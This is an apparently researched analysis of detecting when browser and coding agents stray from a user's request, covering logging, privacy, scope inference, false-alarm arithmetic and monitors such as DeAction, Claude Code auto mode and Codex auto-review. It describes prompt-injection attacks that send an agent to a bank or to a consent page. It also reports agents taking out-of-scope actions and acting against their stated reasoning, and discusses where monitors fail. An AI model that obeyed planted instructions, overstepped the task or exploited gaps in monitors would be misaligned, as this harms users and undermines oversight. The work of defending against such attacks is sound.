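When an agent and a user share a browser, an analyst first has to establish which of them clicked. In October 2026, OpenAI upgraded its ChatGPT extension to fill in forms and send messages in the user's own Chrome tabs. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, the extension can act on sites where the user has already signed in. The agent's actions and the user's then reach the website from the same account and browser.

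Mouse and scrolling data can help to tell agent sessions from human ones. For *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a popular browser automation tool. Of the four detectors that had only the labels "human" and "bot", three each classified between 30 and 39 percent of these sessions as human. When Choudhary and colleagues added "agent" as a third label, the new detectors recognised every agent session in their tests. The signal comes from Playwright, which does not produce the stream of small pointer movements and wheel turns that a physical mouse does. It shows how a click was produced, but not whether the click served the task.

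The perfect score may not carry over to a shared browser. The human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHA puzzles, while the agent filled in forms and read Wikipedia, so some of the difference may reflect the tasks. Each session also had only a person or only an agent, whereas a user and an agent may take turns in the same tab. *FP-Agent* (2026), a comparison of seven browsing agents with human users, also found that behaviour separates them better than their browsers' technical characteristics do, especially when several agents use the same browser. Cookies, the identifiers that websites store in a browser, can be no help. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) includes a category for tools whose cookie identifiers also appear in human visits.

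It is simpler for the browser to label the agent's actions as they happen. Berschadski says Chrome's history does this for pages that the agent visits in the background, but does not mention pages that it uses in the foreground. Another solution is to give the agent its own machine. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer. Everything such a computer records should come from the agent's activity, but a service the user has connected to the agent may still record its actions only under the user's account.

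When an agent starts sub-agents to do parts of a task, the log has to record which agent gave work to which, as well as what each one did. Suppose the agent with the tram article had started a sub-agent with the instruction "check the user's account". A judge that compared the sub-agent's log with that instruction would find no mismatch. It would need a link back to the original task, "Summarise this article". AgentSight's family tree provides this link when the sub-agent runs as a separate program on the same computer, but not when it runs on somebody else's server. Wang and colleagues found that logging systems often lose these links.

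An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence than its actions. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) cites research which found that language models frequently take actions inconsistent with their earlier reasoning. For example, an agent might write that it will summarise an article, but then open a bank's website instead. Some tools reconstruct an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. Such a reconstruction is a hypothesis, since the agent never wrote it.

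### The log as a privacy risk

To prove that the agent read the user's last ten payments, a full session record must contain either a copy of the payments or a description of them. If it contains a copy, anyone with access to the log can read the payments too, including security staff and any outside company that runs the detector. Users also lose privacy in sessions with no mismatch, which are the majority, because the log collects the same kind of details when the agent legitimately pays bills or books medical appointments.

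Operators can redact the log, but each redaction hides something from the detector. Removing page contents protects the payments and does not affect a baseline that uses site names. However, a judge could no longer check whether the article was about a tram line or the bank's own fees, and an investigator could not find a planted instruction. Removing the request does more damage, because the judge has nothing to compare the actions with. Replacing the full request with a label such as "summary" would preserve some of that information, and the baseline could still group similar tasks.

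Hiding account numbers would disable the rule about unknown payees and bring back the extra false alarms. Replacing each number with a code that stays the same throughout the log would avoid this, because the rule only needs to check whether the payee has appeared before. Redaction can also produce evidence. CapChain, a system covered in Wang and colleagues' survey of 90 studies, removes fields from messages between agents when the purpose of the message does not justify them, and records each decision. A detector can use this record to identify an agent's attempt to pass on data it did not need, without access to the data.

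Some software limits what it collects. In August 2026, OpenAI released Computer History, an optional feature for Macs that records the user's own activity. According to AI Central's *From Monolith to Middleware*, it stores events such as clicks and keystrokes instead of screenshots, and only for apps and websites that the user has selected. An agent log built this way would protect a user who had not selected their bank, but it would not contain lines 3 to 5.

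Retention rules determine how long the evidence lasts. According to Magic Mirror Security's *chatgpt browser assistants faqs*, which cites OpenAI's documentation, OpenAI keeps screenshots and action logs from ChatGPT's agent mode until the user deletes the chat, then removes them within 90 days. A user who deletes an odd-looking chat may therefore also delete the best evidence of what went wrong.

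Business customers have more control. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes log entries that nobody can change and that a company can feed into its own security tools. According to Cyberhaven's *ChatGPT Enterprise Deployment Documentation*, conversations remain available to the company for up to 30 days after a user deletes them. An investigation that began six weeks after the deletion would depend on the company's own copy. New events can take up to 30 minutes to appear, which is soon enough for an investigation but too late to stop a 19-second session.

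OpenAI's own browser, Atlas, gave companies much less evidence before it shut down in August 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* stated that Atlas did not send events to the compliance log or to security monitoring systems, and that company retention rules might not cover the agent's activity. Users could also clear their own browsing data. A company's detector would therefore have had almost no data to analyze.

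Wang and colleagues suggest that future systems could record more detail once something looks suspicious. This would spare most users the detailed recording, but in the running example, the first suspicious action comes at line 3, after the agent has read the article. If the system had not saved the article's text by then, nobody could tell from the log whether a planted instruction had sent the agent to the bank. A safer compromise would be to keep full contents for a short time and delete them unless a detector flags the session, though this only works if the detector runs before the contents are deleted.

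## Whether a short request settles what the agent may visit

The request "Summarise this article" doesn't mention any websites, so an investigator whose log contains the full request and the full article can still be unsure which sites the request covers. Someone has to infer this, and people who design protections for agents disagree about how far a few words can settle it.

One side holds that a short request implies a narrow set of sites. The word "this" refers to one page, and a person could summarise a printout of it without opening anything else. *ceLLMate* (2025), a design for confining browser agents, relies on this kind of inference. To set the limits, a language model predicts from the user's task which domains the agent will need, and the user confirms the resulting permissions. As in Conseca, this model receives no untrusted content.

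The other side replies that ordinary tasks involve steps users never state. Someone who wants a summary may expect the agent to look up an abbreviation or check a figure, and would find it tedious to say so. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to collect laptop specifications from several retailers and compile them in a note-taking app. They argue that keeping websites apart is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The laptop task requires moving data between sites, and an agent can do harm within a single site, for example by posting private account details in a public comment.

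Both sides are partly right, because they tend to have different sites in mind. Hardly anybody who asks for a summary of a news story about trams expects the agent to log in to a bank, but many would accept a visit to the town council's website.

### How widely ordinary tasks branch

The available counts of websites visited per task come from tasks much longer than a summary. For *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of laborious web searches, seven people did 30 of the tasks and visited an average of 8 websites and 110 pages per task. Every task took at least three websites, so a limit of one site would have been too strict for all 30. Agents may browse differently from people, and a summary should need far fewer pages.

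Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked websites to test protections for agents. Of their 56 harmless tasks, 22 require data to pass from one site to another. They chose this mix so that a protection that blocks every such transfer would make tasks fail. The proportion therefore doesn't show how common such tasks are in real use.

In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) asked 248 people to describe what they had been doing in stretches of their own Chrome history. Of the 2,380 descriptions they received, only 696 passed checks for accuracy, feasibility, login requirements and general quality. Some descriptions were vague or left out necessary details, but Jang and colleagues do not report how many failed for that reason. They then had a language model rewrite the tasks to name specific sites and details such as price ranges. The finished instructions average 272 words, which gives an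 agent, or a judge, far more information than "Summarise this article". Tests on such instructions probably overstate how well either would handle a short request.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on incomplete requests. They took 48 tasks for agents that use software tools, such as setting directory permissions, and made the goal, context or constraints unclear. When the goal was unclear, task completion fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. Some of that drop is built into the test, because it scored agents against restrictions that nobody had told them about. Still, the result shows that an agent can finish the job and follow every word of the request while breaking a rule the user had in mind, and a judge that reads the same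 request can't detect the violation.

### Five variations on the running example

Small changes to the summary request make the right verdict much less obvious. The verdicts below are predictions based on how the three approaches work, not test results.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a news article that reports a company's earnings, and the agent opens a regulator's website to check a filing. A baseline built from past summaries would probably flag the visit unless it grouped financial news separately. A judge that has read the article should accept the visit, because checking a figure plausibly supports the summary. A scope limited to the news site would block it, and the user would get an unchecked summary. A model that derives the scope from the request alone would probably leave out the regulator's site, since the request doesn't mention earnings. Whether the visit fits the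 task depends on whether the filing belongs to the company in the article.

**The article sits behind a paywall, and a payment page loads.** A baseline would flag this, since payment pages are rare in summary sessions. A judge should allow the page but flag the agent if it enters card details, because asking for a summary does not authorise spending. An origin-based scope would block a payment page on another domain but not one on the news site itself, so the user would also need a rule requiring confirmation for purchases. An investigator needs to know whether the news site opened the page by itself and whether the agent submitted anything.

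**A sign-in redirect passes through another domain.** The user subscribes to the news site, which sends the browser to a separate login service and back. A baseline would flag an unfamiliar login domain but soon stop flagging a common one. A judge should accept the redirect if its record shows that the news site started it. A fixed scope would break the login unless somebody had listed the domain in advance. *ceLLMate* lets developers list outside servers that their site needs, such as the one that delivers Amazon's images. The news site's operator can therefore supply part of the deciding evidence by stating whether the site uses this login service.

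What the agent agrees to on a site also matters, not only which site it visits. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes an attack in which the user asks for a summary of a billing update. A planted note claims that the work cannot proceed until someone clears an access review, and a link leads to a consent page on a second site. The log of a successful attack would look much like the log of an honest sign-in, with a second domain and a click on a button, but the click would grant access that the user's task never mentioned.

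**The user asks for a summary of their own bank statement.** The visits could now match lines 3 to 5 of the original log exactly. A baseline that groups all summaries together would flag them, while a judge should accept them at once. A scope would include the bank, though Chrome would still ask the user to confirm. If the log contains the request, the request settles whether the agent may visit the bank. If the user has accounts at two banks, the request may not settle which one the agent may visit. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of instructions for managing software systems, found that agents went out of scope mainly when the instruction didn't identify its target. The agents picked a plausible target from what they could see and acted on it without asking.

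The user may add a second request midway, for example by typing "and check whether my rent went out" while the agent is reading the tram article. A baseline that has labelled the session "summary" would flag the bank visit, and so would a judge that compares the visit only with line 1. A scope fixed at the start would block the visit until the user approved a wider one. The log has to record that the message came from the user and when it arrived, because a message at 09:14:30 cannot justify a login at 09:14:12.

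### When the user and the attacker want the same first step

Sometimes the deciding fact does not exist yet when the agent acts. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, studied when it becomes settled that an agent will follow a planted instruction. They replayed AgentDojo sessions up to the step at which the agent first reads the instruction, then let the agent continue from there several times. Suppose that p(s) is the share of continuations from starting point s in which the agent obeys, and ȳ is the share overall. Then

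V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

is the share of the variation in outcomes that is already fixed when the agent reads the instruction. V is 1 if each starting point always leads to the same outcome, and 0 if they all carry the same risk.

For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, V was 0.91 when the model acted without reasoning first and 0.62 when it reasoned. With reasoning, more than a third of the variation therefore arose after the agent had read the instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a V of 0.52 even without reasoning. A detector that examines a page when the agent reads it can estimate the risk of a hijack, but often cannot predict whether one will happen.

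Jia, Liu and colleagues therefore built a program that looks ahead by continuing an unfinished session four times. A judge model then checks whether the resulting tool calls follow a planted instruction. Its input includes the user's request and the text the agent has just read, but doesn't identify which instruction was planted. With GPT-5 as the judge, this method came close to the best score any detector could reach at that point. GPT-4o did much worse because it could not distinguish planted actions from requested ones.

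Two patterns caused false alarms on the Slack tasks. In one, the agent forwarded to a channel an article that still contained the planted text. The agent helped spread the text but had not obeyed it. In the other, the agent read every channel, as the user's task required, but this was also the first step of the attacker's goal.

Even a perfect judge could not classify that reading step in isolation, because the step is legitimate if the agent then answers the user and part of the attack if the agent then takes the attacker's next step. A detector that must give a verdict at every step will therefore make some errors that no better model could prevent.

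Waiting a step or two before giving a verdict would avoid some of these errors, and it does little harm when the user has asked the agent to read the material anyway. Waiting would be a bad policy for the bank visit, where the agent has access to the user's payments as soon as the page loads. Looking ahead avoids the wait, but each check requires several extra runs of the agent and as many calls to the judge. Looking more than one turn ahead also requires a safe copy of the services involved, which is hard to provide for the open web.

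### How far people disagree about what a request authorises

When a request leaves room for doubt, users give different answers about what they would accept. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's stated goals and 7 went beyond them. One group approved or refused each action, another decided only on actions a model referred to them, and a third first set their own rules.

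The table shows how often participants approved two of the actions that nobody had requested, when the assistant asked them:

| Action | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read recent bank transactions to help with a trip budget | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |

Participants saw the same goals and the same description of each action, but disagreed about the bank transactions. Most welcomed the phone call, although Yan counts it as overreach too. People may approve more freely in a simulation with no real account at stake, but that wouldn't explain the difference in approval between the two actions. Yan distinguishes whether the task authorised an action from whether the person wanted it, and approval is evidence only that the person wanted it.

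People also misjudge what a task needs. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 people which of their data an assistant could share with various tools, and compared the answers with what each tool needed. Nobody got every data type right, and fewer than one in five got at least 90 percent right. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they agreed to share it 78 percent of the time.

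The people who labelled MisActBench agreed far more often, but they had a written definition to apply. Another definition would have changed some of their answers. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), the test agent may open, search and log in to any app, and crosses the boundary only if it writes something in an app that the task does not need. That rule would allow the bank visit in the running example, because the agent only read the account page. This seems too lenient for a browser agent, since reading private data is often the first step in leaking it.

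### What each added fact costs

A list of the user's known contacts helps a detector judge where data is going. It helps little with sites the agent only reads, and DriftNet, which had such a list, still raised false alarms on web tasks. The detector also needs access to the user's address book, which is private too.

A written role suits an agent with one job, if somebody keeps the role up to date. It is less useful when many people share an agent. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) review 21 proposed permission systems and argue that users' needs differ too much for one policy to fit everyone.

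Earlier permissions reveal a user's habits. Wu and colleagues trained a program to predict people's sharing decisions. It was right 66.9 percent of the time without any history, and records from one to four earlier queries improved this by 10.8 percent. The full system was right 85.1 percent of the time, so it still got about one decision in seven wrong. This approach also requires storing the user's past choices, and an old approval can be misleading when the task has changed.

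Asking users to write general rules in advance worked poorly in Yan's study. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but writing the rules took time, so they saved only about 13 seconds out of 142 overall, a difference that could be due to chance. They also blocked less overreach than people who decided on every action separately.

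A stated plan gives the detector something specific to compare with the log. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that explicit limits also affect the agent. When they removed the statement of what Claude Code was allowed to do from otherwise matching tasks, the rate of out-of-scope actions rose from 0 to 17.1 percent. But the user must read and approve the plan, which may take longer than reading a short article, and a plan for the tram story would not cover a paywall.

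An agent can ask the user a **clarifying question**, which interrupts them but gets the answer from the person who knows. This works only if the agent realises that something is missing. Huang and colleagues estimated that if users had answered every question the agents asked, the answers would have rescued unfinished work but left most constraint violations in place, probably because agents rarely ask about a rule they have no reason to suspect.

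*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes three ways research agents respond to vague requests: asking, stating an assumption and carrying on, and not noticing the vagueness. A stated assumption such as "I will also check the company's filing" takes the user almost no effort to read and gives them a chance to object, though a hijacked agent could write a similar line about the bank.

### False alarms that context can remove

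These cases suggest that false alarms have several causes, which call for different remedies:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The log lacks the request | Summary of the user's own bank statement | Record the request |
| The detector has not seen the page | Check of a regulator's filing | Give the detector the article |
| The detector does not know how two sites are connected | Sign-in through another domain | Get a list from the site's operator |
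| The detector uses an outdated task | Second request midway | Compare actions with all the user's messages so far |
| The verdict comes too early | Reading every channel | Wait, or simulate the next steps |
| The judge misreads evidence it has | DeAction's objection to closing a window | Use a better judge |
| The user's intent is undetermined | Bank transactions for a trip budget | Ask the user |

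Undetermined intent differs from the other causes because no record shows whether the user would allow the action. *LHAW* (2026) separates requests with several valid readings from requests that lack critical information. Somebody who asks for help with a trip budget may have decided whether the agent can open their bank transactions but not said so, or may never have thought about it. In the second case, asking the user prompts them to decide for the first time. A flag on such an action is therefore not clearly a false alarm, and a benchmark that labels the action "aligned" or "misaligned" substitutes its designers' judgment for a decision the user never made.

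A detector could report these actions separately as needing a decision, and call a visit a "mismatch" only when no reasonable reading of the request allows it. Yan's model reviewer worked roughly this way, since it could only allow an action or send it to the user. It sent the user all 7 actions that went beyond the day's goals and 3 of the 11 that the goals required.

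## How false alarms multiply when real deviations are rare

Most of a detector's flags can be wrong when real mismatches are rare, even if the log and the request contain enough information to judge every step correctly. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 7 in every 100 legitimate steps. On a benchmark where almost half the steps are mismatches, those errors are a small share of all flags. In ordinary use, an agent might take a thousand legitimate steps for every mismatch, so the same detector would raise about 70 false flags for each real mismatch, whether or not it caught the mismatch.

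### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms are the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses a medical test to illustrate the problem. The test is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because healthy people with a wrong result far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is.

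Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting 10 records. Only 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70 percent of intrusions, 58 percent of its alarms are still real. But if it wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 1,000, only about 2 percent of its alarms are real, even if it catches every intrusion.

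Axelsson doubted that people would tolerate even one false alarm for every real one. He had no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would stop trusting the alarm at that rate.

The same calculation works for agents. With recall r, base rate b and false-positive rate f,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

The top of the fraction is the share of all steps that are mismatches and get flagged. The bottom adds the share that are legitimate but get flagged. When b is tiny, 1 − b is almost 1, so even a small f can make flagged legitimate steps outnumber flagged mismatches.

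### DeAction when one step in 1,000 is a mismatch

DeAction's best result on MisActBench, with GPT-5.1 Thinking as the judge, was a precision of 89.9 percent and a recall of 76.8 percent. The false-positive rate follows from these figures:

1. MisActBench has 1,000 misaligned steps, so DeAction caught 768 of them.
2. Those 768 correct flags were 89.9 percent of all its flags, so it raised about 854 flags, of which about 86 were false.
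3. The benchmark has 1,264 aligned steps, and 86 out of 1,264 is about 6.8 percent.

Now suppose that the agent takes 100,000 steps and that 100 of them are mismatches. DeAction would catch about 77 of the mismatches and wrongly flag about 6,800 of the other steps. Its precision would be about 1.1 percent, so a person reading the flags would find one real mismatch in every 90 or so. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates:

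| Share of steps that are mismatches | DeAction's precision | False-positive rate at which half the flags would be real |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (MisActBench) | 89.9% | 61% |
| 1 in 20 | 37% | 4.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.008% |

Better recall would barely improve precision. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, DeAction's precision would rise only from 1.1 to 1.4 percent if it caught every mismatch.

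The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true rate must vary with the agent, its tasks and how often attackers target it. The false-positive rate may also be an overestimate, because benchmark steps are probably harder to judge than routine ones. MisActBench leaves out trivial steps, and many of its aligned steps come from sessions under attack. DeAction's live tests also suggest that routine steps are easier to judge. With GPT-5.1 Instant as the judge, DeAction wrongly flagged about 25 percent of aligned steps on MisActBench, but on OSWorld's ordinary tasks it flagged only 15.9 percent of all steps, including any real mistakes. Even if GPT-5.1 Thinking's false-positive rate were a tenth as high on routine steps, or about 0.7 percent, nine flags in ten would be false at this base rate.

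MisActBench is also too small to show whether a detector meets the 0.08 percent target, which would mean about one false flag among its 1,264 aligned steps. Even if a detector raised no false flags on those steps, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 0.24 percent, by the usual 95 percent confidence bound, and its precision could be as low as about 25 percent.

### From steps to sessions

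A session contains many steps, and each gives the detector another chance to be wrong. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless session of n steps would be

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a per-step false alarm rate f of 6.8 percent, DeAction would flag about 30 percent of harmless 5-step sessions, 76 percent of 20-step sessions and 97 percent of 50-step sessions. To flag only 1 percent of harmless 20-step sessions, it would need an f of about 0.05 percent.

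In practice, the errors aren't independent. A judge that interprets one task too narrowly may wrongly flag several steps in a row, while it flags none on an easy task. The false flags are then concentrated in fewer sessions, so the formula overstates how many harmless sessions get a flag, although the total number of false flags stays the same.

### Fifteen detectors on harmless data

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured both effects for detectors that look for instructions planted in an agent's tool outputs. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack and no language model, so all 339 outputs were harmless. Liu counted a task as stopped if a detector flagged any of its outputs.

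One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1 percent of the outputs and would have stopped 69.1 percent of the tasks. It flagged only 0.5 percent of ordinary web pages, so a team that had tested it on those would have expected very few false alarms. Some false alarms are hard to understand. For example, another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message that said only that a password had been updated.

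The next table compares three of the detectors with what the formula predicts for tasks with 3.5 outputs each, the average here:

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks stopped if errors were independent | Tasks actually stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |

Tasks differ in length, which explains some of the gap between the last two columns. But all three detectors ran on the same tasks, so length alone can't explain why Prompt Guard 1 flagged more outputs than ProtectAI v2 yet stopped fewer tasks. More of Prompt Guard 1's false alarms must have fallen within the same tasks.

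These detectors flag pages or records that look like attacks, whether or not the agent did anything wrong, so their error rates don't apply to a judge like DeAction, which evaluates actions. The lesson about test data still applies, because any detector's false-positive rate depends on the legitimate material it processes. A judge tested on tidy desktop tasks could do much worse on websites full of pop-ups and sign-in redirects.

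Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on data resembling what agents read, did much better than ProtectAI v2. On AgentDojo, it flagged none of the 339 harmless outputs and caught 82.2 percent of injected ones at a threshold that allowed 1 percent false positives. Its false-positive rate is not zero, though, because it flagged 0.7 percent of 1,533 harmless outputs on τ-bench, or about 11. Liu used simulated tools and fixed attacks, and expects real outputs to give different absolute rates. But which detectors flag too much was fairly consistent between the two benchmarks, so a team could usefully test detectors by replaying harmless sessions from its own agent.

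### Checking flagged steps a second time

A second check can reduce false alarms by reviewing whatever the first one flags. If the two checks wrongly flag shares f₁ and f₂ of legitimate steps, and their errors are independent, the combined false-positive rate is f₁·f₂. Two such checks that each wrongly flag 5 percent of legitimate steps would together wrongly flag only 0.25 percent.

DeAction's two checks together raised far more false alarms than they would have if their errors were independent. Ning and colleagues ran its quick check and its full analysis separately and together on a sample that included 324 aligned steps. Their precision and recall figures imply that the quick check alone wrongly flagged about 27 percent of these steps and the full analysis alone about 9.3 percent. If the errors had been independent, the combined rate would have been 2.5 percent. The actual rate was about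 9.6 percent, or 31 steps. That is one more step than the full analysis flagged alone, presumably because a model's answers vary from run to run.

Nearly every aligned step that the full analysis misjudged had also failed the quick check, which is unsurprising because both used the same model, screen and history. The quick check cut the average time per step from 13.1 to 11.3 seconds but did not reduce false alarms.

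A second look worked far better in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In this mode, a model decides on many actions that the coding agent would otherwise ask the user to approve. A fast filter, told to block when in doubt, first answers only yes or no. If it flags an action, the same model considers the action again and reasons it through before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and on two sets of dangerous actions:

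| | Fast filter alone | Filter, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed, of 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous and the miss rates measured on the 52 real actions held, the reasoning stage would raise precision from about 1.1 to 17 percent. It would also more than double the misses, though with only 52 actions, each one changes the miss rate by about 2 points. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the reasoning stage alone, so the two stages' errors may overlap here too. The reasoning stage cleared about 95 percent of the filter's false flags, whereas DeAction's full analysis cleared only about two thirds of those from its quick check.

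### Raising the threshold

Many detectors produce a score, and an operator can demand a higher one before the detector raises a flag. This always reduces false alarms, but it also lowers recall, sometimes disastrously. Liu compared PIGuard with a judge built on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which also read the user's request. The precision figures below assume that 1 tool output in 1,000 contains an attack:

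| Detector | Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Default | 20.0% | 73.1% | 0.4% |
| PIGuard | Strict | 1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen judge | Default | 6.7% | 77.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen judge | Strict | 1% | 57.4% | 5.4% |

When attacks are rare, precision depends almost entirely on the ratio of recall to false-positive rate. The Qwen judge's false-positive rate fell much faster than its recall, so its precision rose nearly fivefold. PIGuard's recall fell faster than its false-positive rate, so the stricter threshold produced fewer flags, and a smaller share of them were correct. Harmless outputs such as the password message already scored as high as real attacks, so no threshold can separate the two.

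Even the strict results somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because Liu set each threshold with the same harmless outputs that the detectors were tested on. A team would have to set the threshold in advance. The test also included only 585 harmless outputs, so a false alarm rate of 1 percent means about six false alarms. The sample is too small to show what recall would be at a rate of 0.08 percent.

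Some loss of recall may be worth accepting. OpenAI chose modestly lower recall for a model that reviews code, reasoning that people bypass tools that are slow or noisy.

### Scoring whole sessions

A detector can also wait and judge the session as a whole. Mismatched steps tend to occur together, as in lines 3 to 5 of the invented log, while at least some false flags stand alone. Suppose a security team using DeAction opens a session only after two flags. If errors were independent, the team would open about 40 percent of harmless 20-step sessions, compared with 76 percent if it opened them after one flag. In sessions with three mismatched steps, those steps alone would produce at least two flags about 86 percent of the time. A session with only one mismatched step would need a false flag to reach two, and would get there about 65 percent of the time. Because false flags also cluster, the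 real reduction in false alarms would probably be smaller.

A detector trained to judge sessions should do better than a count of flags. If 1 step in 1,000 is again a mismatch, sessions have 20 steps and mismatches come in threes, about 1 session in 150 would contain a mismatch, a much more favourable base rate than 1 in 1,000. DriftNet, which caught 98.5 percent of compromised sessions and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the others, would then have a precision of about 31 percent. Flagging every session in which DeAction flagged any step would give a precision below 1 percent. But DriftNet's rates come from short synthetic sessions, so they may not hold for real ones.

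Waiting for more evidence also gives the agent time to go further. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. For the bank visit, the second flag could come no earlier than line 4, when the agent is already signing in. If the judge failed to flag either line 3 or line 4, the second flag would come at line 5, just before the agent read the payments.

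### Weighing flags by possible harm

A detector doesn't need the same threshold for a bank as for a weather site. Let p be the probability that a flagged step is a real mismatch, H the harm if nobody stops it, and C the cost of stopping a legitimate step. Stopping the agent is worthwhile if p·H is greater than (1 − p)·C, that is, if

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose that interrupting a legitimate step does 1 unit of harm, a mismatched visit to a bank site does 1,000 and a mismatched visit to a weather site does 2. The agent should stop before a bank visit if the probability of a mismatch is above 0.1 percent, but before a weather visit only if it is above 33 percent. A DeAction flag with a precision of 1.1 percent would therefore justify stopping before the bank visit but not before the weather visit.

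Checking only visits to sensitive sites can also raise the base rate. In the invented logs from the earlier baseline example, 20 of 10,000 summary sessions visited a bank, and at least 18 of those visits were legitimate. If the other two were mismatches, the base rate among bank visits was 1 in 10. DeAction's precision would then be about 56 percent, assuming its error rates were the same for bank visits as for other steps.

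OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, limits review in a similar way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews only actions that would leave a sandbox, a restricted area in which Codex works freely. In an illustrative internal snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. Even if all 7 refusals were mistakes, they would make up 0.07 percent of all actions, close to the 0.08 percent target. The rate can be this low because the reviewer never sees 93 percent of actions, which also means it cannot catch a mismatch inside the sandbox.

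Any ranking by harm is only as good as someone's guess about where harm can occur. For example, a visit to a weather site seems harmless, but the address the agent opens could contain the user's one-time code.

### When a model reads the flags

Low precision matters much less when no person has to read the flags. In the example of 100,000 steps, DeAction raises about 6,900 flags. A person who spent one minute on each would need 115 hours to read them. If a second model reviewed them instead, and each review cost about 1.1 cents, the same as a full DeAction check of one step, the total would be about 75 dollars.

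The agent can also recover from a false flag. Anthropic says that a false flag in Claude Code leads to a single retry, since the agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way. DeAction's results on OSWorld are consistent with this, because agents completed about as many tasks with its flags as without them. In the Codex snapshot, the agent found a safer path after 4 of the 7 refusals, so only 3 of the 720 actions interrupted a user. Manual approval would have interrupted a user for all 720.

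People may not be better reviewers than a classifier when there are many requests. In an Anthropic study published in August 2026, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while Claude Code's classifier blocked 937, according to the website Hyrax. The testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* states that the classifier's rate did not fall in longer sessions. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product, but the testers' decline fits Axelsson's worry about operators who stop trusting their alarms.

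The reply works less well when false flags cluster. Claude Code stops and calls the user after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If errors were independent and occurred 0.4 percent of the time, three false refusals in a row would almost never happen. But a judge that has misunderstood the task may reject every retry for the same reason.

It also applies mainly to live sessions. When an investigator reads a finished log, the agent can no longer try again, and somebody has to decide whether a stranger could have seen the user's payments. A second model can shorten the list of flags by dismissing some of them, but at the rates Anthropic measured on its 52 real cases, the reasoning stage would wrongly dismiss about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the fast filter had caught.

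## What detectors in use have reported, and what is done with a flag

Most of the error rates so far come from benchmarks, but a few companies have published results from detectors they run on their own employees' agents. Snowflake, which sells cloud software for storing and analysing data, has published the most detailed count of false alarms. It reviewed 610 sessions that its detector had flagged and confirmed 21 of them, or about 3.4 percent, as real detections.

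### Snowflake's figures

Snowflake described its detector in two posts in October 2026. A small, cheap model screens each session and sends any that might be dangerous to a larger reasoning model, which examines them with more context, such as the user's role in the company and permissions. Each model returns a decision, the evidence for it, a short reason and a confidence score.

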